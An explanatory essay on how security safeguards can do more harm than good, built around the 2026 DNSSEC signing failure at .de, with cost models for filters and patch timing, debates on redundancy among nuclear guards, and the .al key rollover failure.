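# When Hastily Added Security Mechanisms Cause More Harm Than They Prevent

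## What a security mechanism adds to a system, and the ways it can fail

On 5 May 2026, a fault in the digital signatures that protect German internet names made websites ending in .de unreachable for many users for about three hours. According to the *Final Report* (2026) from DENIC, the organisation that runs .de, the fault arose during a routine replacement of a signing key and involved no attacker. Most of the signatures DENIC's software produced did not match the published key, so servers that check signatures to reject forged answers rejected genuine ones.

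A security mechanism, or safeguard, is a component added to a system to prevent or detect attack or misuse. It does not deliver the service itself. A website visitor wants the page, and the signature check, firewall rule or content filter on the way to it helps only during an attack. At other times, it has at best no effect on the service. Somebody also has to maintain it, and its keys, rules and software are further parts that can break. People often add safeguards in a hurry, because an attack has begun or a new weakness has become public, and the hurry may make failures more likely. Even if it does, the protection may still be worth having.

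### How a name lookup works, and what signatures add

Computers on the internet find each other by numerical address, while people use names. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into addresses. Pappas and Keromytis describe a lookup of www.example.com in *Measuring the Deployment Hiccups of DNSSEC*. The browser passes the name to a small program on the same machine, which forwards it to a resolver, a server that an internet provider or company runs to look up names for its users. If the resolver has no stored copy of the answer, it queries a root server, at the top of the DNS hierarchy, which returns the servers responsible for .com. A .com server returns the servers responsible for example.com, and one of those returns the address. The resolver stores the result for a limited time so that it can answer the next user immediately.

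A zone is a part of the hierarchy under a single management, such as the root, .de or example.de. In the original design, a resolver could not reliably tell a zone's real answer from a forged one. An attacker who inserted a false address into a resolver's cache could send all of that resolver's users to the wrong machine.

DNSSEC, the DNS Security Extensions, closes that gap with signatures, as described in *DNS Security Introduction and Requirements* (Arends, Austein and colleagues, 2005). The operator of a zone creates a pair of keys, signs each set of records with the private key, and publishes the signatures and the public key alongside the records. A validating resolver checks the signature and accepts an answer only if it verifies. Because the signature travels with the record, a stored copy is as easy to check as a fresh one. DNSSEC does not hide anything, and Arends and colleagues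 state that it does not protect against attempts to overwhelm a server.

The resolver still needs a reason to believe that the public key is the right one, and the chain of trust supplies it. For example.de the check runs as follows:

1. The resolver starts from the root's public key, which its operator or software maker has installed in advance.
2. With that key it verifies a signed record in the root zone that holds a fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of the key for .de.
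3. It fetches the .de key, compares it with the fingerprint, and uses it to verify a signed record in .de that holds the fingerprint of the key for example.de.
4. It fetches that key, compares it in the same way, and verifies the address itself.

Most zones have two keys, one to sign the records and another to sign the first key. The parent zone holds a fingerprint of the second key, so an operator can change the first without involving the parent.

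If a link fails, the resolver cannot verify anything beneath it. A mistake at .de therefore affects every name that ends in .de, including names whose owners never adopted DNSSEC. A resolver may accept an unsigned answer only if the parent zone provides signed proof that it holds no fingerprint for the name. Otherwise, an attacker could defeat DNSSEC by removing the signatures. So when the signatures on .de's proofs of absence became invalid, validating resolvers rejected unsigned names too. IANIX's *de DNSSEC Outage* (2026), a page critical of DNSSEC on a private site, lists amazon.de and spiegel.de among them.

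Signed zones also need regular maintenance. An operator can leave ordinary DNS records alone for years, but has to renew signatures before they expire. Operators also replace the keys from time to time, and during this process, called key rollover, the old and new keys, the signatures and the cached copies around the world all have to agree. Arends and colleagues warn in their security section that DNSSEC adds considerable complexity, and that switching on validation may make entire legitimate zones unreachable through configuration errors or bugs.

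Ten years later, Ebersman, Kumari and colleagues (2015) reported in *Definition and Use of DNSSEC Negative Trust Anchors* that misconfiguration had been the most common reason validation failed, and that rollovers had apparently caused many recent cases. They gave no counts and described a period of transition, but several of them worked for companies that run large resolvers and would have had to deal with the complaints.

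### Firewalls, filters and monitors

A web application firewall protects a website from hostile requests by inspecting each request before it reaches the site's servers. Operators supply the rules, which are mostly patterns typical of attacks, such as a fragment of a database command in a field for surnames or a file path that leads out of the public folder. When a request matches a rule, the firewall blocks or records it, depending on the rule. Much of the appeal is speed. After researchers publish a weakness in popular software, a firewall operator can write a rule against it long before every site owner has repaired the software. A company that runs one firewall for many sites can protect or break them all with a single change.

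Developers of AI systems use similar safeguards. A safety filter is a classifier that checks an AI model's inputs or outputs and blocks what it scores as dangerous, such as instructions for making a weapon. The operator chooses the score at which blocking starts, and a stricter setting blocks more harmless requests as well as more dangerous ones. Developers also train the model to decline some requests, so a user whose request is refused often cannot tell whether the model or a filter refused it. A monitor watches activity over time. While an AI agent (a model that can run commands and operate other software) works, a monitor can read the log of its actions and raise an alert or halt the agent. If the alert goes to a person, the protection depends on that person reading it.

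Pattern rules and classifiers estimate whether a request is hostile, so they produce false positives, legitimate requests treated as hostile, even when every part works as designed. A signature check gives a definite result, and when DNSSEC blocks a genuine answer, somebody has made a mistake with a key, a date or a piece of software. Better operations can in principle bring DNSSEC's wrongful refusals close to zero, but a filter's operator has to decide how many false positives to accept.

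### Failing closed and failing open

Any safeguard in the path of a service needs a rule for what happens when it cannot determine whether to allow a request. A mechanism fails closed if it blocks everything it cannot approve, including when the mechanism itself is broken. It fails open if it lets everything through when it is broken. For example, if the classifier in front of an AI model crashes, a service that fails closed stops answering, while one that fails open keeps answering without a filter.

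The usual argument for failing closed goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which lists eight design principles for protection. One of them, which they credit to E. Glaser, is "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a system should deny access unless a rule grants it. The passage is still standard teaching, and Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduced the page for a university course on computer security. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates the idea with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency.

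Saltzer and Schroeder prefer mechanisms that grant permission to mechanisms that work by exclusion, because people are more likely to notice errors in the first kind. If a programmer makes an error in a mechanism that grants permission, it will probably refuse somebody who should have access, and that person will complain. Saltzer and Schroeder call this refusal "a safe situation, since it will be quickly detected". An error in a mechanism that works by exclusion tends to let in somebody who should be kept out, and nobody complains because ordinary users don't check whether they can access things they shouldn't.

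That is a good argument, but it assumes that refusal does little harm while it lasts and that the people who notice the fault can repair it. Neither was true in the .de case. When a registry publishes bad signatures, users notice within minutes but can do nothing. Many blame their internet provider, as Ebersman and colleagues point out, though the provider's resolver is working correctly. A broken safeguard that fails closed can also refuse everybody, while a working one refuses only hostile requests and a few others.

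Massacci takes the objection further in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, arguing that Saltzer and Schroeder assumed people use a computer system to get information. Someone who is refused information is no worse off, but someone who is refused control of a machine may be much worse off. Massacci cites the pilots of the Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX who tried in 2019 to override software that was pushing the nose down. His other example is a heating system in the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, which restarted endlessly when an attack cut its internet connection. Neither is a security mechanism in the sense used here, since the aircraft's software guarded against a stall and the heaters were trying to reconnect. The examples still show that denying a request can be unsafe, so a designer has to check whether denial is safe in the system being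 built.

Resolver operators have settled on a compromise in which the software fails closed, but a person can then override it manually. They do this with a negative trust anchor, a temporary instruction to skip signature checks for one named part of the DNS. Ebersman and colleagues say that trained staff must first confirm that the cause is a mistake, because an attacker who had taken over the zone's servers could produce much the same symptoms. They also say that the exception must never be automatic, must expire, and should not last longer than a week.

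Cloudflare, which runs a large public resolver, used an equivalent override for .de. In *When DNSSEC goes wrong*, Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley (2026) defend the choice by arguing that refusing answers has no security value once everybody knows about the fault and the registry is fixing it. This goes slightly too far, since they concede that the override left .de names open to forgery while it lasted. They also give a better defence, which is that a small chance of forgery for some hours was preferable to the certainty that many people could not reach the sites they wanted.

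### Four ways a safeguard does harm

An outage like the one at .de is only the most visible kind of damage. A safeguard can do harm in four ways:

- It blocks legitimate use. A firewall rule against database attacks rejects a programmer's question on a forum because the question quotes a database command.
- It brings down the system it sits in. Bad signatures at .de cut users off from sites whose own servers were working normally.
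- It opens a new hole or gives an attacker a lever. Arends and colleagues note that an attacker can feed a resolver needlessly complex chains of signatures and so use up its computing power.
- It stops protecting while people rely on it. An operator leaves a negative trust anchor in place after the zone is repaired, and users see no sign that nobody is checking signatures for that zone.

Some of these harms are easier to see than others. An outage makes the news and usually leads to a report. A person whose harmless request is blocked by a filter may go elsewhere without complaining, and a safeguard that has silently stopped working leaves nothing to report until somebody exploits the gap. Public incident reports will therefore overrepresent outages. Sometimes a silent failure is discovered only because it was part of a more visible one. DENIC had three tools continuously checking the .de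 zone, and all three detected the bad signatures, but the notifications went astray and nobody acted on them in time.

### What "hasty" can mean

Haste can mean several different omissions. A team may cut testing short. It may skip a staged rollout, in which a change goes first to a small share of systems and spreads only if nothing breaks. It may have no quick, rehearsed way to withdraw the change. Or it may test for months in an environment unlike the real one, where the fault cannot appear.

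The signing system at .de belongs with the last of these. DENIC put it into service in April 2026, after tests, an external audit and a period of parallel running. In production the system used three hardware security modules, devices that hold signing keys. The software was supposed to create one key pair and load it into all three, but it created a different pair for each. DENIC's test environment had only one module, so the fault could not appear there. Nothing checked the signatures before publication either, though DENIC has since promised to add part of this check. Nothing in DENIC's account, such as a deadline or an emergency, suggests that anyone was rushing, so "hasty" fits only in the loose sense that a precaution was missing.

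A security mechanism can do harm even when it is introduced slowly and carefully, so it helps to keep that loose sense of "hastily" separate from real time pressure. Engineers published the first specification of DNSSEC in 1997 and rewrote it several times before operators finished signing at the root servers in May 2010. Pappas and Keromytis ran lookups from about 300 machines around the world during the final step, and on around 4% of the networks they saw a pattern of failed lookups that they attributed to the change. They inferred this largely from failures that began the same afternoon. If they are right, more than a decade of preparation did not prevent these failures.

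A story about a safeguard that went wrong may support more than one claim, and each needs its own evidence. A good incident report can establish that the mechanism did harm. Showing that haste caused the harm requires judging whether the missing test or slower rollout would have caught the fault, and whether it was missing because people were in a hurry. For .de, a test with several modules would probably have caught the fault, since it would have run the faulty code, but there is no evidence that the test was missing because of haste.

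The third claim is that the mechanism caused net harm, meaning that it caused more harm than it prevented over the same period and population. This is by far the hardest claim to establish, because attacks that fail or that nobody attempts leave little to count. DENIC's report gives the length of the outage but doesn't estimate how many forgeries signatures have prevented since .de adopted them in 2011. Adoption figures offer a rough substitute. Hoffman (2023), in *DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC)*, calls DNSSEC the best current practice, yet cites estimates that fewer than 10% of the names used for websites are signed and that resolvers validate only about a third of queries. Hoffman (2026), in a draft replacement, keeps both figures. He concludes that people often consider the value of deploying DNSSEC lower than the cost. That conclusion reflects what operators believe, and each operator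 mainly weighs the costs and benefits to their own organisation.

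## When a safeguard costs more than it saves, in theory

Whether a safeguard does net harm depends on a handful of quantities, and writing them down makes it easier to see which ones an argument has left out. Over a fixed period, such as a year, and counting everybody the safeguard affects:

net harm = R + O·C + F·H + V − S·L

- S is the number of attacks the safeguard stops, and L is the average loss from one such attack.
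- R is the running cost, including staff, machines and the delay to each request.
- O is the number of outages the safeguard causes, and C is the average cost of one.
- F is the number of false positives, and H is the average harm from one.
- V is the expected loss from any new hole, meaning the probability that an attacker uses it multiplied by the damage.

If the result is positive, the safeguard costs more than it saves. Silent failure has no separate term because a mechanism that has stopped protecting still costs R every year while S falls to zero. A broken mechanism increases O if it fails closed and reduces S if it fails open.

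S is easy to overstate. A blocked attack counts towards S only if it would have done damage and the attacker doesn't get in some other way, so a firewall log showing thousands of blocked requests may represent little saved harm. Suppose a filter catches 95% of hostile requests, and an attacker rewords the same request 20 times. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past, the attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, and the filter stops only about 36% of such attacks.

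The terms also affect different people. A shop that puts a firewall in front of its website bears R and gets most of S·L, while a customer whom the firewall wrongly blocks bears part of H. The shop can therefore benefit from a safeguard that does net harm when everyone is counted.

Security researchers have done similar calculations for intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer or network for signs of a break-in. In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) calculated a detector's expected cost from its error rates and the costs of its errors, then used it to work out how best to operate the detector.

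### When most blocked requests are harmless

Even an accurate filter can produce a large F·H, because harmless requests usually far outnumber hostile ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are hostile. If a filter catches 95% of the hostile requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest, it stops 95 attacks and blocks about 5,000 legitimate requests. Fewer than 2% of the requests it blocks are hostile.

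Ignoring running costs, outages and new vulnerabilities, this filter does more good than harm only if 95·L is larger than 5,000·H, which means that stopping one attack must prevent more harm than about 53 false blocks cause. A filter that keeps advertising out of a forum may not meet that standard. If the attack would empty somebody's bank account and a false block wastes a minute, the filter is well worth having, even though 98% of its blocks are mistakes.

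The break-even point is much more sensitive to some of these numbers than to others:

| Invented case | Attacks stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | False blocks per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 95 | 5,000 | 53 |
| Filter catches every attack | 100 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Filter wrongly blocks 0.25% | 95 | 2,500 | 26 |
| 10,000 of the requests are hostile | 9,500 | 4,950 | 0.5 |

Perfect detection barely reduces the number of legitimate requests blocked per attack stopped, while halving the false positives halves it. The last row is the most relevant to hastily added safeguards. During a wave of attacks, the share of hostile requests rises, and a crude rule written in ten minutes may prevent much more harm than it causes. Once the wave has passed, the same rule may do net harm if nobody removes it.

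The argument goes back to Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which applied Bayes' theorem to intrusion detectors in 2000. The base rate is the share of all events that are hostile, and the fallacy is to ignore it when judging whether an alarm is real. Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen users, 1,000,000 new log records a day, and two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. At ten records per event, that makes 100,000 events a day, of which two are hostile.

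Suppose a detector at this site misses nothing and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000. It produces about one false alarm a day, and two thirds of its alarms are genuine. At a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, which still sounds accurate, it produces about 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of its alarms are genuine.

A detector that only raises alarms doesn't block anyone, but its false positives take up the security officer's time. The officer learns to ignore it, so a large F makes S smaller. Axelsson cites studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most operators have lost all faith in an alarm by the time half of its signals are false. He also repeats old advice to burglars to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

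Axelsson then compared his requirement with published tests. Detectors that flag anything unusual raised at least ten times too many false alarms. Some detectors that look for known patterns of attack came close to meeting the requirement, though he doubted whether the results would hold on real networks. He had assumed the number of intrusions, and nobody had measured how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. He also wrote that proving detectors could not meet the requirement would take as much work as proving they could.

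An operator has options besides building a better detector. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond.

### When waiting costs more than a fault

Deploying a safeguard early stops attacks that would have succeeded while the team was still testing, so S goes up. It also leaves more faults undiscovered, so O, F and V may go up as well. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, modelled this choice for patches, which software makers issue to fix security weaknesses. A patch repairs a product and isn't a separate safeguard, but an administrator deciding when to install one faces the same problem.

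In their model, two probabilities change with t, the time since the patch came out. The probability that an apparently sound patch is faulty, p_fail(t), falls because other people install it and report problems. The probability of a break-in on an unpatched machine, p_breach(t), rises as attack tools spread. (It eventually falls again when attackers lose interest, but the model leaves that part out.) The two costs are then:

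cost of patching at time t = p_fail(t) × cost of recovering from a bad patch + cost of installing it

cost of not patching = p_breach(t) × cost of recovering from a break-in

Beattie and colleagues advise patching as soon as patching costs no more than not patching. If installation costs almost nothing and a break-in costs k times as much to clean up as a bad patch, the rule becomes p_fail(t) ≤ k·p_breach(t), where p_fail(t) is the probability at time t that the patch is bad and p_breach(t) is the probability of a break-in.

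To estimate p_fail(t), Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Twenty-four entries had no patch to assess. Of the remaining 112 patches, the makers revised or withdrew 20, or about 18%. Three of the replacements were also faulty. When Beattie and colleagues plotted the number of problems with a lasting fix against the days since the patch came out, the curve bent at about 10 days and again at about 30. They recommend patching at one of those two points.

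I would not rely on those numbers or advise an administrator to, because half of the 20 faulty patches took more than 17 days to come to light, so somebody who waited ten days would still have installed at least half of them. Beattie and colleagues also could not find usable figures for the other curve, p_breach(t), and told administrators to estimate it for their own sites, so the recommended delays are based on data for only one side of the trade-off. They admit in a footnote that the delay would work much less well if everybody adopted it, because somebody has to install a patch before others can learn from the result.

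In *Microsoft and Security*, a post to a security mailing list about the study he co-wrote, Shostack noted that administrators remember bad patches and forget sound ones. That would tend to make them wait longer to patch than the figures justify.

A simple invented case shows how the best delay depends on the two costs. Suppose a team has written a new safeguard and can test it for t days before deploying it. The expected damage from remaining faults is 10·exp(−t/5), so it starts at 10 and shrinks as testing goes on. Each day without the safeguard costs 1 in expected attacks. The total expected cost is:

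10·exp(−t/5) + t

Deploying at once gives an expected loss of 10. The lowest expected loss is about 8.5, from deploying after about 3.5 days of testing. The first day of testing reduces expected damage by 1.8 and adds only 1 in exposure. The fourth day reduces it by slightly less than 1, so from then on waiting adds more loss than it prevents.

Now suppose attacks do twice as much harm, so that each day of exposure adds 2 units of harm. Even the first day of testing removes only 1.8, so the team does best to deploy at once. Haste can therefore be right, even if the safeguard breaks and a longer test would have caught the fault. To show that haste was a mistake, a critic also has to show that the extra testing would have been worth the exposure, given what the team knew at the time.

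The same example shows that the total risk is not always lowest where the two curves cross, contrary to the rule that Beattie and colleagues give. With exposure at 2 a day, the curves 10·exp(−t/5) and 2t cross after about 2.8 days. Deploying then gives a total risk of about 11.3, compared with 10 for deploying at once.

Testing also helps only if it can reveal the fault. More weeks of the same tests at DENIC would not have reduced the risk of the .de outage. In the formula, such a fault adds the same amount however long the team waits. A quick way to withdraw the safeguard reduces that amount because it shortens any outage. If quick withdrawal cut the initial expected damage in the example from 10 to 4, deploying at once would be best even with exposure at 1 a day.

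### How added safeguards can undermine each other

After the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, meaning that parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault spreads before anybody has time to understand it. An extra safety device adds more parts and interactions, so it can make such a system less safe. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* mentions a near-meltdown at the Fermi reactor, where an emergency safety device broke off and blocked a pipe that carried coolant to the core.

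Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) applies a similar argument to guards at nuclear facilities. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials urgently tried to deploy more guards. Sagan points out that leaders need to be seen to act after a disaster, even when they don't know what would help, and warns that more guards could mean less security.

One of his reasons is that a single failure can disable every safeguard. If a car has three independent brake circuits and each fails one time in ten, all three fail together only one time in 1,000. But backups are rarely that independent. In an example that Farnam Street reprints, Sagan assumes that 40% of failures in a jet engine destroy the other engines too, for instance by starting a fire. Suppose also that each engine fails one time in ten, a figure invented here for illustration, and that the aircraft can fly on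 any one engine. The chance of a crash is then 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two, 11.5% with three and 15.1% with four, so adding engines beyond the second makes the aircraft more dangerous. Similarly, a recruit who works for the attackers can disable the protection that all the other guards provide.

Sagan's other reasons concern people. Guards and reviewers, unlike engines, may work less hard when they have a backup. Norman, in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), suspects that this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. The crash was apparently caused by switches installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the craft.

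People may also take greater risks because they feel protected. Sagan interprets the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger this way. Managers at the company that made the boosters at first wanted to postpone the launch because of the cold, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that a second rubber seal stood behind the first. The cold then weakened both seals. This interpretation is disputed, and other accounts blame pressure to launch on time or NASA's rules about what counted as evidence of danger.

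Norman adds that the most dedicated workers will defeat a safeguard that stops them from doing their jobs. They prop open locked doors and write down passwords they can't remember. A large F can greatly reduce a safeguard's S because legitimate users find ways around it.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, describes how a nuclear plant that needs more guards quickly may give its existing guards longer hours, check recruits less thoroughly and cut their training. Bunn cites interviews with guards and other evidence that this was happening at some American plants after regulators ordered tighter security. The harm comes from the hurry, since the same number of guards, recruited slowly, would have been better rested and better trained.

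But Bunn mainly argues that Sagan has shown that extra guards can backfire, without showing how often they do. In one of Sagan's models, a single guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn changes one assumption, so that each extra guard multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85. The force then becomes much more effective than in Sagan's version and never collapses. With a multiplier of 0.95, it approaches 100% and stays there. There was no public data to show which curve was right, and Bunn suggested collecting some from the mock attacks that American plants already used to test their guards.

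Other specialists were more dismissive. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought redundancy as Sagan discussed it had little relevance to nuclear security. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought an earlier article in the same journal had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy.

Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, put Sagan's three mechanisms into a computer simulation. Only infiltration by hostile recruits reduced security on its own. Guards who relied on each other wasted money and made the effect of infiltration worse, while greater risk-taking brought the system closer to the point where infiltration could do serious damage. When managers in the simulation expanded supervision along with the guard force, security no longer collapsed. The simulation can't show how often safeguards backfire either, because its results depend on assumed numbers,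 such as a twentyfold rise in the chance of infiltration once the guard force is 20% larger than managers can supervise.

### Why averages mislead when one fault hits everybody

The formula uses averages, and two safeguards with the same average can carry very different risks. Suppose a million websites use a safeguard, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an outage because of it. If the faults are independent, about 1,000 sites go down each year, and the number hardly varies. If all the sites share one piece of software, there may instead be a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that all million go down together. The expected number of outages is 1,000 a year in both cases.

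An operator's past record gives a poor estimate of O. After ten years, there is a 99% chance that the shared fault has not yet happened, in which case the operator will estimate O at zero. If it has happened, the estimate will be at least a hundred times too high.

Each outage also does more harm when everybody is affected at once. If one online pharmacy is down, its customers can use another. If all of them are down, some people go without medicine, and the engineers who could help are all busy with their own systems. Multiplying the harm from an isolated outage by a million therefore understates the total. A single repair may restore service for everybody, as it did at .de, which partly offsets the extra harm.

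An individual site owner cannot see the difference, because the risk to that site is 1 in 1,000 either way. Each owner may choose sensibly, yet together they may create a risk that none of them has considered. But attacks can also affect many sites together. A worm, a program that spreads by itself from one vulnerable machine to the next, can hit every unprotected site at once. The worst day with a safeguard should therefore be compared with the worst day without one, rather than with an average day.

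A staged rollout limits the damage from a shared fault without a long delay. In the invented case, exposure causes 2 units of damage a day and deploying everywhere at once causes 10. Suppose the team first deploys the safeguard to 1% of systems for a day, and that day of real use reveals 90% of the expected damage in time to prevent it elsewhere. The faults that appear that day cause about 0.1 units of damage, the remaining faults cause 1, and leaving the other 99% of systems exposed for the day causes about 2. The total is about 3.1, less than a third of the damage from deploying everywhere at once. This reduction depends on the fault appearing during that day, so the trial would not catch a signature that expires a month later.

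## Signing and validation failures that made services unreachable

A short trial would not have revealed the fault behind the .de outage of 5 May 2026. DENIC had put its new signing system into service in April, but the defect was in the code that creates new keys, so it did no damage until DENIC replaced a key.

### Three keys with one label at .de

The system was DENIC's third since it began signing .de in 2011. It combined Knot, a standard name server program, with DENIC's own software. One of DENIC's programs was supposed to create one key pair and copy it into each of three hardware security modules, but it created a different pair for each. According to an addendum in DENIC's *Analysis of the DNS outage on 5 May 2026* (2026), the software then published the public key from one pair, as if all three pairs were identical, and signed with all three modules.

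Each signature carries a key tag, a short number that tells a resolver which published key to check it against. All three keys had the tag 33834. When a resolver received a signature from one of the other two modules, it tried the published key with that tag and the check failed, so only about a third of the signatures were valid. With every change, the system re-signed the record that holds the zone's version number, so that record was sometimes valid and sometimes invalid.

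The shared tag puzzled specialists. Software calculates the tag from the key, and there are 65,536 possible values, so three different keys would almost never share one by chance. Someone on a DNS operators' mailing list asked how it could have happened. Sivaraman (2026) replied in *de DNSSEC issue root cause* with DENIC's addendum, which describes the three key pairs but doesn't explain why they shared a tag.

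Unsigned names failed too, because many of the proofs that .de held no key fingerprint for them also carried bad signatures. To make these proofs, the software scrambles the names with a hash function, sorts the results, and signs statements that no name with a fingerprint lies between two neighbouring values. Each proof therefore covers a range of unrelated names, which can all fail if its signature is bad. *Kurzer Ausfall, große Wirkung*, a report in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, cites an analysis by the security company Blackfort Technology that gives this as the reason the railway's bahn.de and the news site spiegel.de both failed although they share no infrastructure. In the resolver logs that IANIX published, the errors for unsigned names were "not all NSEC3 records secure" (NSEC3 records are these proofs), so one bad proof among several was enough to make a name fail.

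During the outage, DENIC (2026) announced that the fault affected all DNSSEC-signed .de domains. An owner of an unsigned site who read this might have looked for the fault in their own servers. IANIX took the announcement as evidence that DENIC didn't understand its own outage, though DENIC had also said it was still looking for the cause.

The accounts disagree about when the outage began. DENIC's *Technical issue with .de domains resolved* (2026) gives 19:57 UTC (21:57 German time), while Kerber's *de DNSSEC issues ?* (2026) and Neuteboom and colleagues at Cloudflare both give about 19:30 UTC. Kerber tried to report the fault by email, but the mail server rejected DENIC's address because it ends in .de. DENIC began distributing a correct zone at 22:08 UTC and was back to normal at 23:15.

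### Stored answers and overrides

Resolvers keep copies of recent answers, so most names did not fail at once. On Cloudflare's public resolver, failures jumped at the start and then climbed for about three hours as the copies expired. The number of successful answers hardly changed, because Cloudflare's software uses an expired copy when it can't get a valid new one. Neuteboom and colleagues add that the failure count overstates the number of people affected, since browsers and other programs often retry a failed lookup three times or more.

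*de zone serving malformed RRSIGs over NSEC3 (2026)*, a message an operator posted during the outage, lists google.de and heise.de as still working on Google's resolver, while denic.de and bahn.de failed. The resolver was apparently answering for the first two from stored copies. A resolver has a stored copy only if somebody looked the name up recently, so a small business with few visitors would have had less of this protection than a popular site.

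Some operators also turned off validation for .de with a negative trust anchor. Quad9's *DE ccTLD Issue Identified* (2026) records that Quad9, a non-profit resolver service, installed temporary anchors and removed them once the fault appeared to be fixed. Cloudflare applied its equivalent at 22:17 UTC, nearly three hours into the outage and nine minutes after DENIC began distributing a correct zone. The override ended the failures on Cloudflare's resolver, but it came too late to prevent most of them. At best it spared users part of the hour DENIC needed to recover, so the stored copies probably helped more.

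Cloudflare's resolver made diagnosis harder by returning an error code that meant it could not reach the .de servers, when the problem was a bad signature. Neuteboom and colleagues attribute the wrong code to a bug in their software.

Operators also had to decide whether they were looking at a mistake or an attack. In *NTA for DE installed on 1.1.1.1 around an hour ago*, Strotmann argued that a zone's operator should announce as soon as possible that it has ruled out an attack, since others need to know this before they override signature checks. He wondered whether the internet needed a central, trusted source of such information. Someone else on the list suggested that resolvers could subscribe to negative trust anchors automatically. Replying in the same thread, Marco (2026) asked what would happen if someone compromised such a central service. Whoever controlled it could switch off signature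 checks for any zone they wanted to forge.

IT-Administrator reports that many German internet providers run resolvers that do not check signatures, so their customers could still reach .de sites, while users of Google's, Cloudflare's and Quad9's resolvers could not. IT-Administrator's later article *DNS-Sicherheit* (2026) notes that the providers' customers were spared by accident and have no defence against forged answers. But it adds that on an encrypted website, a forged address normally produces a certificate warning, which makes a silent hijack difficult. DNSSEC therefore adds more protection for email and unencrypted services than for most websites.

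### Whether "hasty" fits DENIC

DENIC had tested the new system, run it in parallel with the old one and paid for an external audit, which is more preparation than most software gets. On miek.nl (2026), an engineer who has reviewed and written many incident reports went through DENIC's final report line by line and criticized it mainly for having no timeline and little technical detail, and because half of the promised measures were vague.

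He also thought DENIC could easily have tested with several modules, because free software can imitate them and an organisation of DENIC's size could buy another one anyway. DENIC was now promising a second audit, and he asked why the first had missed the fault. He particularly disliked the plan for a faster switch to a backup copy of the zone, because DENIC didn't say whether it would practise the switch before an emergency.

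DENIC says its developers introduced the faulty code while making improvements, but the published facts don't show whether they did so before or after the audit. This makes it hard to judge whether haste played a part. If they added the code after the audit, they may have rushed it into service, but if it was already there, the auditors missed it.

The case that DENIC's alerting was at fault is much stronger, because its three checking tools worked but nobody acted on their warnings in time. Working alerts would have shortened the outage whether or not anyone had rushed, and would probably have cost less than a longer test programme.

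DENIC has suspended further replacements of these signing keys until it has improved its tests and development process. That is sensible after such a failure, but a long suspension would give up some protection. IANIX's record of the zone shows 1,024-bit signing keys, which are short by current standards, and that is a good reason to replace them regularly.

Neuteboom and colleagues argue that the outage doesn't discredit DNSSEC, because any technology can fail its users when somebody misconfigures it. Nobody, they say, dismisses undersea cables just because an operator left one exposed to sharks. They also point out that every .de name would fail if the registry's servers became unreachable, with or without DNSSEC.

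Their second point is right, since dependence on the registry comes from the hierarchy of names. The cable comparison is weaker, because people need a cable to carry their traffic even if it sometimes breaks, whereas the lookup would still have worked without signatures. Whether signatures are worth having depends on how many forgeries they stop, which we can't learn from an outage or a comparison with cables.

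### How Albania's domain lost its signatures

The operator of .al, the Albanian communications authority AKEP, tried to replace a key on 3 July 2026. The root zone holds the fingerprint of .al's key, so a safe replacement keeps the old key in service until the root has the new fingerprint and resolvers' old copies have expired. Cloudflare (2026) reconstructed what happened instead, with times in UTC:

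| Time | Change | Effect on resolvers that check signatures |
|---|---|---|
| About 14:15 | AKEP publishes a new key and withdraws the old one | The root's fingerprint matches no key, so lookups start to fail |
| About 17:00 | AKEP removes the new key without restoring the old one | The zone has no key at all, and lookups still fail |
| 17:15 | Cloudflare overrides the check for .al | Lookups work again for Cloudflare's users |
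| About 19:15 | AKEP has the fingerprint removed from the root | Lookups recover elsewhere, but .al is now unsigned |

Restoring the old key at 17:00 would probably have repaired the chain, since the root still held its fingerprint. AKEP instead took a step that looks improvised under pressure. But these are an outsider's observations, and AKEP may no longer have had the old key. Cloudflare tried to contact AKEP before overriding the check and got no reply, partly because AKEP's contact addresses ended in .al. Kerber had run into the same problem with DENIC.

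AKEP had not restored the fingerprint when Cloudflare published its account later that month. Without it, every .al name lost DNSSEC protection, even those whose owners had signed their zones correctly. In terms of the net harm formula, the failed replacement first caused an outage and then left the safeguard unable to stop any attacks.

Negative trust anchors carry a similar risk on a smaller scale. Until 2026, an answer that a resolver had accepted under an anchor looked the same as one it had checked, so a program could not tell that the protection was off. If an attacker had forged .al answers during those hours, a mail server or payment system would have received no warning. Operators could announce their anchors on a status page, but only people who looked for the notice would see it.

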